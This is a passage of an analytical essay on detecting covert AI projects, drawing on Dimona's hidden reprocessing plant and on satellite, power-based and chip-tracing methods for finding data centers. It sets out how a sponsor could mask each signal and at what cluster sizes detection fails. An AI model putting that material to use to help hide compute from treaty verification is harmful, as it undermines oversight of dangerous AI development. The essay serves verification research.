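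An American committee's report of December 2, 1960, stated outright, and correctly, that the Dimona project included a plant for separating plutonium. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, know of no other US intelligence report that did so. Later estimates assumed that Israel had not yet decided whether to build such a plant. Nobody has explained why the earlier finding disappeared.

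This mistake affected how officials judged the risk. In October 1964 Prime Minister Levi Eshkol asked to postpone the next visit until after Israel's election in November 1965. US agencies calculated that the reactor could produce 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium in the nearly two years between visits. They worried that Israel might use the time to build a reprocessing plant, but it already had one under construction.

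The Americans were probably too reassured by searches that found nothing, since their visiting teams were less likely to find a hidden plant than they believed. Repeated visits added less evidence than the same number of independent checks would have, because whatever fooled one team could also fool the next.

In February 1967 several Israeli sources told the US embassy that Israel had finished, or was about to finish, a reprocessing plant at Dimona. Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, wrote in *Nuclear Developments* that he could neither prove nor disprove this. One of the 1966 visitors had estimated that Israel could install a small plant within 12 to 18 months without any new construction visible from outside. Such a plant could process enough fuel for one or two bombs a year. Hughes also worried about 80 tons of unaccounted-for uranium concentrate that Israel had reportedly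 bought from Argentina. With extra uranium, Israel could change the reactor's fuel often, as weapons production required, and have a reasonable chance of going unnoticed.

Hughes wanted the next team to settle the matter. That April, the team reported that Dimona had no reprocessing plant "in existence or under construction". About a month later, just before the Six-Day War, Israel secretly assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

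### Vanunu

The public learned about the underground plant in October 1986, when London's *Sunday Times* published an account by Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, with photographs he had taken inside. Francis Perrin, who headed France's atomic energy commission from 1951 to 1970, then confirmed that France had helped build the plant. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu shortly before the article appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison.

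It is still unclear when the US government learned the truth. Robert Webber, the embassy's science attaché in the mid-1960s, was convinced that Israel wanted nuclear weapons and hinted that it was deceiving the visitors. He may have been the only American official at the time who understood what Dimona was for.

### An ally that Washington did not want to confront

Israel hid the reactor site from most of the US government for almost three years, though if Brugioni remembered correctly, the CIA's photo analysts found it within a few months. It hid the reprocessing plant from official visitors throughout the 1960s. A large building in open desert was hard to hide from a camera, unlike much of the work at Biopreparat, but outsiders could learn what was underneath it only from someone who had been inside.

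Even a fairly short delay in discovery helped Israel. Cohen and Burr think that if the United States had found the reactor a year or two earlier, it might have persuaded France and Norway to stop helping. By December 1960 construction was well advanced, and Eisenhower had only weeks left in office.

His officials were angry in private but cautious in public. One senior diplomat advised colleagues not to cast doubt on Israel's expected announcement, and another tried to calm the agencies and protect Israel's aid. President Johnson was less insistent than Kennedy had been. In 1969 President Nixon secretly agreed with Prime Minister Golda Meir to accept Israel's nuclear status as long as Israel kept it secret.

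Dimona is therefore an imperfect test of how long a state can hide a large project. American officials might have searched harder and believed the warnings sooner if an enemy had been building the reactor. But an enemy would probably not have let American scientists visit, so the United States would have had to rely more on photographs and informants.

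## How hard a large data center is to hide

From above, a data center's main building could be mistaken for a warehouse, and the site has no feature as distinctive as Dimona's reactor dome. Analysts recognize a large AI site mainly by the power and cooling equipment around the building, because AI chips need a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat.

### What a large site looks like from above

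The Federation of American Scientists studied how data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts appear in electro-optical satellite images, which look like ordinary photographs. Analysts can identify the main features at a resolution of 50 centimeters per pixel.

| Feature | How it looks from above | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building, with a flat and often pale roof | Warehouses look similar |
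| Substation | A flat gray lot with steel frames and transformers | It may be indoors, or serve a neighboring factory |
| Gas turbines | Rows of large units with round exhaust stacks | Many sites get their power from plants elsewhere |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes beside the hall | They have few distinctive features |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with large round fans on top | Air-cooled sites do not need them |
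| Chillers | Boxes, some with many small fans | Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors |

A site that draws 300 megawatts gives off roughly 300 megawatts of heat. Ordinary satellite cameras record reflected sunlight, so they cannot measure this heat, but thermal cameras can. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects such images to show useful signs of activity at data centers but has not yet tested this. Thermal images could help an observer tell whether a finished site is running, whereas cars in the parking lot in an ordinary photograph show only that staff are probably there.

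A large site is easiest to spot during construction. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and then install cooling equipment and substations. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so an observer has many chances to photograph the work. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of computer racks the owner plans to install.

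Construction also requires unusual deliveries. A large electrical transformer can weigh more than 100 tons and has to travel by rail or on a special trailer. Local officials and drivers delayed by it are likely to notice.

### Ajman: checking a builder's announcements

In October 2024 Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt AI site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's announcements with satellite images from May 2024 to November 2025.

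The first announcement was accurate. A free European satellite image from the day before showed the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground, even though each pixel covered ten meters. An image from May, five months before Khazna announced the project, showed two construction yards there.

A later announcement was less accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed that builders had not finished the foundations. The steel frame seemed to be nearing completion only in late August, though Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

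Analysts could therefore correct a builder's claims using free or cheap images, but they knew where to look because Khazna had announced the project. According to the study, finding even a very large data center without such a lead may not be feasible, since the buildings can look too ordinary to stand out. The study's method is therefore much better for monitoring a suspected site than for searching a whole country.

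### Memphis: estimating power from outside

The second case was Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI has about 200,000 chips. In 2024 the local utility published a satellite image on which it had marked an existing 8-megawatt substation and the location of a future 150-megawatt one. A 2025 image showed a third substation about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. This matched the utility's announcements that it was already supplying xAI with 150 megawatts through the first two substations and was building the third to supply another 150.

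This was a good estimate, but it relied on the utility's figure for a similar substation nearby. An analyst looking at a secret site would probably have no such figure.

Epoch AI instead estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. Researchers identify the type of cooling in satellite images, count the units and measure their fans. A model then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Because nearly all the electricity becomes heat,

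power ≈ number of cooling units × heat each unit can remove

A data center with 200 cooling units that can each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat could run at about 300 megawatts. The capacity of each unit is much less certain than the number of units, because nobody can tell from a photograph how fast the fans are turning. According to Epoch AI's method notes, quoted by 404 Media, the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, so an estimate of 300 megawatts could mean anything from 150 to 600.

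Epoch AI's cooling-based estimate for Colossus was 200 to 500 megawatts, a range that includes the published 300. At 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, the site uses about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. At that rate, the estimated range would correspond to 133,000 to 333,000 chips. The estimate is accurate enough to show that Colossus is one of the world's larger AI sites, but not to check a detailed declaration under a treaty. If a state declared 300 megawatts for a site that used 450, the estimate would not reveal the difference.

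Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz similarly objected in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips at a site.

Counting objects is easier than estimating power. In spring 2025, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus, although the company had permits for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12.

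### What the surveys miss

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news, permits or existing databases before it studies satellite images. In November 2025, its map covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media. The other 85 percent was not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI had started with the largest American data centers and was still expanding its search.

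Its survey is weakest for sites below about 100 megawatts, which can be too obscure to appear in the news. At Colossus's ratio of chips to power, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 67,000 chips, more than three times the 20,000 in the cluster that Sastry and colleagues used as an example. Smaller data centers can also occupy existing commercial buildings that lack the distinctive equipment of a large campus. Large sites can be hard to spot too, since some Amazon designs have no clear external signs of cooling.

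Open-source observers have practical problems too. Recent high-resolution images can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, and clouds may cover the site when the satellite passes. An intelligence service with its own satellites can photograph more places more often and presumably finds more data centers, though how many more is secret. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally, which suggests it doesn't consider their present methods sufficient.

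Images also rarely reveal who uses a site. An observer could look for unusual security, but commercial data centers also have fences and guards.

Observers also have many sites to sort through. In a joint report with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, Strider (2025) counted more than 250 AI data centers in China. Chinese organizations owned 207 of them, and 106 of those were operating. It also identified 856 organizations involved in building or owning the data centers, 88 of which had documented ties to the PLA, China's defense industry or organizations under US sanctions. A contractor's work for the military on other projects does not show who will use a data center, so Strider, which sells intelligence to companies and governments, goes too far in concluding that the building program had military aims from the start.

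### How much compute could a state keep back?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of superintelligent AI. *AI 2040* recommends such a deal but does not predict it. Its supplement on covert projects estimates an 80 percent probability that the share of the world's AI compute China could secretly keep is between 0.1 and 1.4 percent.

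The estimate assumes that China begins competently diverting chips a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the verification measures the authors recommend. The percentage is a share of the world's compute at the start of the deal. Compute counts as hidden if the United States lacks "unambiguous evidence" of a violation, so American officials might still suspect a project or even know roughly where it was.

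Much of the verification would start by tracing chips rather than searching for buildings. Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing Plan A* explains that most AI chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The post estimates that they would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is near the top of the plan's estimated range for a covert project, so the 98.5 percent figure is cautious.

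Customer records would be less useful for tracing smuggled chips, since the recorded buyer no longer has them. China may already have more than 500,000 H100 equivalents in smuggled chips, the amount the covert project has in one branch of the scenario, but a government would still have to collect them from many buyers.

The estimate is a judgment by a small group that wants governments to adopt such a deal, so the group has some incentive to believe that verification would work. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) admits that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. No historical case can test the percentages directly, because no government has tried to account for all the world's AI chips.

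### From chips to megawatts

The scenario assumes a world total of about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029. The branch with a covert project of 500,000 therefore gives it

500,000 / 200,000,000 = 0.25 percent

of the total. At Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the project would need 750 megawatts, nearly 80 percent as much as xAI's Colossus 2.

This conversion is approximate, since Colossus does not use only H100s. Livermore's El Capitan needs only about 0.7 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, though its power figure may leave out some of the cooling. These are the results at both rates:

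| Covert compute (H100 equivalents) | Share of world total | Power at 1.5 kW each | Power at 0.7 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (low end of the range) | 0.1% | 300 MW | 140 MW |
| 500,000 (branch of the scenario) | 0.25% | 750 MW | 350 MW |
| 1.5 million (median before allowing for detection) | 0.75% | 2,250 MW | 1,050 MW |
| 2.8 million (high end of the range) | 1.4% | 4,200 MW | 1,960 MW |

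Even the smallest amount would exceed 100 megawatts if all the chips were in one place. Chips made in 2029 will probably use less power for the same work, which would reduce every figure in the table.

The chips might also be at several sites. If observers have an independent probability d of finding each of n sites, the probability that they find at least one has the same form as the yearly risk of a leak:

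1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If observers have a 30 percent chance of finding each of eight sites of about 94 megawatts, they have a 94 percent chance of finding at least one. If the chance per site is only 10 percent, the chance of finding at least one falls to 57 percent. The 30 and 10 percent figures are made up, and the calculation assumes that the searches are independent, which real searches would not be, just as the visits to Dimona were not. The calculation also doesn't account for whether observers would recognize the site they found as part of a covert project.

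A covert project with 0.25 percent of the world's compute would still be large by today's standards, with 500,000 chips compared with 200,000 at Colossus. But the AI Futures Project expects it to progress slowly. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100 equivalents go to AI research and development, so the open projects have about 200 times as much compute for research as the covert one.

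The gap would widen as the world built more chips. If the world total doubled every year and the covert project got no new hardware, its share would fall from 0.25 percent to about 0.03 percent in three years. The authors let compute grow under their plan for this reason. They also think governments would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100 equivalents by 2040, even without better lie detectors or other new technology, though they are less sure.

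Algorithmic progress is the main weakness in this argument, because the plan would make all AI research public and a covert project could use it. The plan therefore also calls for limits on this progress. If researchers still found a much more efficient way to train AI, 500,000 H100 equivalents might be enough for a dangerous system.

### Experiments too small to find

Much of the work on better algorithms would not need a large data center. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Barnett found that developers had needed less than eight H100 equivalents of computing capacity for around half of the innovations. Around half also took less than about 10²¹ operations in total.

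An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the arithmetic common in AI training. If eight of them reached 35 percent of that speed, 10²¹ operations would take

10²¹ / (8 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35) ≈ 361,000 seconds

or a little over four days. At 1.5 kilowatts each, the chips would draw 12 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

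A promising result on eight chips may not hold on thousands. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that several of the most important innovations gave different benefits at small scales than at large ones. Practitioners have also reported that many ideas do well in small experiments but poorly in large ones. A developer that wants to advance the frontier therefore has to test its ideas with more compute, which Scher says makes the work easier to detect.

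The two findings are compatible. Barnett's is about the compute developers used to invent a method, while Gundlach's is about how much the method helps in a larger model. A covert team could therefore invent a method on eight chips and still need thousands to learn whether it was worth using.

Those larger tests could still be hard to detect. At Colossus's power use per chip, the 512 chips that DeepSeek used to turn an existing model into R1 would draw less than 1 megawatt, far below the 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI's survey becomes more reliable. A larger cluster makes a project easier to detect only if it is large enough for someone to notice, or if staff or suppliers reveal it.

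Readers of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* disagreed about how far small-scale research could go. One thought researchers would probably discover an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely because about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. But that figure describes past methods, and the first reader was worried about a new one. Scher concludes that nobody has publicly established how much a lack of compute holds back frontier research.

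A legal ban could discourage much frontier AI research even if inspectors could not see it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level if the research became a crime, though he calls this speculative. A ban would do little to deter researchers whose own state had secretly authorized them to continue.

Scher thinks AI research seems harder to detect than past weapons programs, because it needs relatively few chips, and chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. This claim holds best for nuclear weapons. The Soviet enrichment plant at Novouralsk drew about 1,000 megawatts, and the power from a car charger could not have produced enough uranium for a bomb. The largest AI sites now use nearly as much electricity as that plant did, so a state would have similar trouble hiding one. Biological weapons programs are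 more like small-scale AI research, since laboratories like Biopreparat's can pass for civilian ones.

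## Comparing the signals

A project too small to stand out on satellite images still needs people, money and chips. Observers with limited time have to choose which of these to look for, and the best choice depends partly on how hard each is to hide.

### From hardest to easiest to mask

The ranking below orders the signals by how hard they would be for a sponsor to mask, with the hardest at rank 1. Nobody has measured these differences, so the ranking is an editorial judgment drawn from the historical cases. It assumes that the site uses at least 100 megawatts and that most of the chips come from abroad.

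| Rank and signal | How a sponsor masks it | What masking costs the project | What remains visible | Who can still see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical site | Disguises it or splits it into smaller sites | Slower construction, more builders who know | Buildings, power lines, cooling equipment | Anyone with satellite images |
| 2. Hiring and staff | Recruits privately, uses false employers, isolates staff | Fewer willing recruits, higher pay, slower teamwork | Gaps in public careers, and what insiders remember | Intelligence services, reporters, former colleagues |
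| 3. Purchases | Orders through intermediaries | Higher prices, delays, less help from the manufacturer | Invoices, customs and shipping records abroad | Foreign governments, banks, analysts with trade data |
| 4. Money | Uses classified budgets, cash reserves or separate companies | Weaker checks on waste and fraud | Large changes in totals, lenders' documents | Cleared legislators, auditors, lenders |
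| 5. Organizational identity | Registers new companies or renames old ones | Paperwork, and a name without a reputation | Shared addresses, directors and phone numbers | Anyone with access to company registers |
| 6. Training data | Uses public text, state archives and other models' outputs | Less expert feedback, more cleaning | Labeling work, unusual account activity | Contractors, rival developers |
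| 7. Publications | Stops publishing or limits the readership | Less outside criticism, unhappy researchers | Old papers and a sudden silence | Cleared readers; outsiders see only the silence |

A large site is the hardest signal to hide because it needs electricity and cooling, and observers can photograph it without permission. Staff rank second because employees know about the project even if it hides its job advertisements. Purchases are third because a foreign seller keeps records that the buyer cannot delete. Money is fourth because even a large payment can be hidden in a much larger budget. Company names are fifth because changing one is quick and cheap, though a shared director or address may connect the new name to the old one. Training data is sixth because much of it is free or already held by states. Publications are the easiest to hide because a sponsor can stop them without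 anyone's help, and many companies already withhold them for commercial reasons.

These ranks measure how hard a signal is to hide, not how much it reveals. Photographs of Dimona showed the reactor but not the underground reprocessing plant, whereas one engineer who defects may be able to explain a whole project.

The order would also change for a different project. If the sponsor bought its chips from a domestic manufacturer, purchases would fall to near the bottom, because the same government could keep the seller's records secret. The site would also rank lower if it were smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. By the paper's conversion, 10 megawatts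 can power about 10,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's survey is weakest below 100 megawatts, which is ten times that limit. The two figures probably differ because recognizing a data center in a picture is much easier than finding one in a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that their figure rests on a single analysis. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

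### What a state can do that a firm cannot

A state can hide several signals by decree. It can classify budgets and papers, confine staff to guarded sites and close company registers to foreigners. It can also use these powers over the private firms it employs.

A firm has to deal with people it does not control. Its investors want accounts, its utility has to know how much electricity it needs, and its employees can resign and join a competitor. Scher points to the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their companies' financial reports and sets criminal penalties for false statements. A privately held firm avoids many of these reporting duties, but if it borrows billions of dollars, its lenders will ask for similar information.

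A court can issue a warrant for police to search a firm's computers. Researchers usually record their ideas and experiments because the work is difficult without notes, so the police may find a detailed history of their research. Nobody has the same power over a foreign state. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

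Secrecy on this scale slows a state project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the rules at highly secure American sites. Computers have no connection to outside networks, few people are allowed to work in more than one area, and some zones ban even fitness trackers. According to the article, a secret national AI project would probably need further measures, including investigations of its hardware suppliers. AI researchers are used to sharing code and looking things up online, so many would find these restrictions frustrating. A firm could copy some of them but would struggle to keep its staff if competitors did not.

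Firms have one advantage over states because commercial secrecy looks normal. A company that refuses to discuss its next model attracts little suspicion, while a foreign intelligence service is probably already watching a rival state's weapons laboratories. This advantage helps a firm hide from the public and its competitors more than from its own government, which can demand tax, payroll and electricity records.

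The hardest case for outsiders is when a state helps a firm hide its AI development. They may find a violation and still not know whether the government ordered it. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at who reported it. A government should normally notice a violation on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one could indicate complicity. But a government that had missed the violation would look equally complicit.

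### Going dark after years in public

Some covert projects are secret from the start, while others take over work that was public for years. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use political scientist Vipin Narang's terms for the strategies of a state that wants nuclear weapons. A "hedging" state builds up its abilities under a civilian program and puts off the decision to make a bomb. A "hiding" state pursues the bomb in secret, and a "sprinting" state builds it quickly and openly. A state can switch strategies, for example from hedging to hiding if foreign surveillance weakens.

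If a government classified the work of a well-known AI laboratory, outsiders would already have years of staff lists, papers, permits and satellite images, and would know a lot about the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, and they think further work would leave only about a million unaccounted for. Investigators who know a chip's owner may not know where the chip is, but they can ask the owner.

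These records become less useful over time. If the laboratory doubled its stock of chips every year after it became secretive, the last public count would cover only an eighth of the total after three years. Its best-known researchers might also have left by then, and their replacements might never have published anything.

A project that is secret from the start has no public activity whose end outsiders might notice. However, it has to assemble everything in secret, which takes longer and gives its security staff no chance to practice on harmless work. Its researchers will also have public histories unless it trains them itself, so each senior recruit presents the same problem as a laboratory that becomes secret after working publicly.

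When a public laboratory starts working in secret, observers already know it exists and need to find out what it is doing now. They may not know to look for a project that was always secret. Biopreparat's institutes were an intermediate case, because they were publicly known as civilian laboratories but their purpose was secret from the beginning.

Timing would matter even more under a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden older chips only once, when the agreement began. A sponsor that waited until after that search to hide chips would have to take them from sites inspectors already knew about. The AI Futures Project's estimate of what China could hide assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal.

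### Five signals or one

Several weak signals can together give a good chance of finding a project. Suppose five signals each have a 30 percent chance of exposing it in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 83 percent

Now suppose one security system suppresses all five signals, so that they are either all hidden or all exposed. The chance of detecting at least one is then still 30 percent, so watching five signals is no more likely to reveal the project than watching one.

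Real cases lie between these extremes because a sponsor controls some records and not others. A ministry may be able to suppress job advertisements, papers and company records with the same orders, but it cannot edit a foreign supplier's invoices or another country's satellite images. If the ministry's three signals are either all hidden or all visible, and the other two are independent, the observer in effect has three chances to detect the project instead of five, and the overall chance of detection is 66 percent.

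An observer can easily overestimate how many independent signals they have. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining permits, electricity use, water use, job boards and satellite images. The data for the first three comes from US government agencies, and a government that wanted to protect a project could stop publishing all three at once. Satellite images would still be available, which supports the Federation of American Scientists in treating them as an independent check.

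Signals are also linked if the observer does not know how good the project's security is. Suppose there is an even chance that it is good, so that each signal has a 10 percent chance of exposing the project in a year, or poor, so that each has a 50 percent chance. The average is still 30 percent, but the chance that at least one signal exposes the project is

½(1 − 0.9⁵) + ½(1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 69 percent

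If the project exists and no signals appear in the first year, the probability that its security is good rises from 50 to 95 percent, and the chance of exposure in the second year falls to about 44 percent. Someone who assumed five independent signals would still put that chance at 83 percent, and so would be much too reassured by a second quiet year.

Checking more signals also produces more false alarms. If each of five independent signals appears by mistake in 10 percent of innocent organizations, 41 percent of those organizations will show at least one. Requiring two signals cuts this false alarm rate to 8 percent, but it also lowers the share of real projects detected from 83 percent to 47 percent. The likelihood ratio improves from about 2 to almost 6. It makes sense to treat one signal as a reason to look further and two as a reason to confront the organization.

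A determined sponsor would also look for the route where it is least likely to be caught. It might build a hidden data center, secretly use a declared one, or lie about what a declared one is doing. Baker and colleagues argue that the overall chance of catching such a sponsor is roughly the chance on that route. If inspectors would catch a hidden site 80 percent of the time, secret use of a declared site 60 percent and a false declaration 20 percent, the sponsor would lie, and the relevant figure would be 20 percent, which better satellites would not change. In practice a sponsor may misjudge the odds or find the safest route too expensive, so the actual chance may be higher.

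### When hiding leaves its own trace

Hiding these signs can itself attract attention, as when researchers stop appearing at conferences, a database closes to foreigners, or a company won't answer questions about a building that uses a lot of power. Such events are useful evidence only if the observer knows how often they happen for ordinary reasons.

Suppose 10,000 researchers have the skills a project needs, and about 200 of them drop out of public view in a normal year because they retire, change fields or join start-ups that do not announce their work. If 250 disappear this year, the extra 50 deserve investigation. But an observer who knows only that the usual number is between 100 and 300 cannot tell whether 250 is unusual. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many AI researchers drop out of view in a normal year. Fifty people missing from one narrow specialty would be easier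 to notice than fifty from the whole field.

Closed databases are even weaker evidence, because a closure usually covers every subject. But if a government withdrew only papers about training models across several data centers and left the rest of computer science open, it would reveal what it considered sensitive.

Data exist on how common some physical signs are. Koopmanschap and Barten use a US government survey of commercial buildings, which found that 43 percent of buildings above 18,500 square meters had cooling towers, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs a large cooling system, so a row of tall cooling towers beside a building that small would be unusual. But 3 percent of a million small buildings is still 30,000, and an analyst would need another clue to choose among them.

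A cluster of 1,000 H100s doesn't need distinctive cooling equipment, because it can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Heavy, constant electricity use has many innocent explanations. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and aluminum smelters and paper mills also run around the clock. An inspector can test some of these explanations. Baker and colleagues note that anyone can check quickly, and with near certainty, whether cryptocurrency mining has produced valid results. If an owner claimed to be mining but could not show any results, that would cast doubt on the claim.

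Building a data center in an unusual place to avoid satellites also creates witnesses, and it is unclear how much this would hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says that nobody had seriously investigated whether observers could detect data centers on the seabed, and considers heat, sound and images as possible means of detection.

### What verification researchers would combine

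Most researchers want to combine methods, but they disagree about which ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six included satellite surveillance, five included electricity monitoring and five included whistleblower protection. Only two included tracking where AI researchers work, and only two included financial intelligence.

The eight proposals behind these counts are not fully independent, since Aaron Scher helped write both of those that would track researchers' employment. The counts also miss some agreement. Baker and colleagues are not counted as using financial intelligence, but they list financial audits among their supplementary methods. Two of the eight proposals include no method for finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals as a group pay more attention to controlling known chips than to finding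 hidden ones, although they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous systems falls.

The disagreement is partly about scale. Baker and colleagues want to oversee the use of thousands of chips for several months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. To find existing chips, the agreement would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence, open sources, electricity data, inspections and whistleblowers. But 16 chips are about one six-hundredth of the smallest cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable. Satellites and electricity meters would be nearly useless at that scale, so detection would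 depend on chip records and people.

Scher and Thiergart would also give chips priority over buildings. Nuclear inspectors have long made a similar choice. Allison and Herzog explain that inspectors concentrate on the plants that make the uranium or plutonium because a state can do the final work on a bomb in a small laboratory. The comparison works for new chips, which come from a few factories, but less well for the millions that companies have already sold.

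Researchers also differ on how much a state can learn without the other side's help. Harack and colleagues think that satellites and spying can reveal another state's broad activities, such as its investments in compute and power, but can't reliably show what its computers are doing. They therefore put more weight on cooperative inspections, which help only at known sites. For covert projects, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best, and thinks open sources are useful mainly against people who are not trying to hide.

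Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification. Three monitor the chips, through features built into the hardware, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These last three are less independent of one another, since a security service that carefully vetted and watched a small team could weaken all of them together. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that problem, but they give a good reason to keep all three. These layers also help protect the other methods, because anyone who tampers with a chip or forges an account might talk.

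Baker and colleagues disagree with Scher about lie detection. Scher would fund research into it and use it when interviewing researchers and officials, even though scientists have not established that current polygraph tests are reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. Baker and colleagues agree that a reliable lie detector would make interviews much more useful, but they do not recommend developing one because governments could abuse it.
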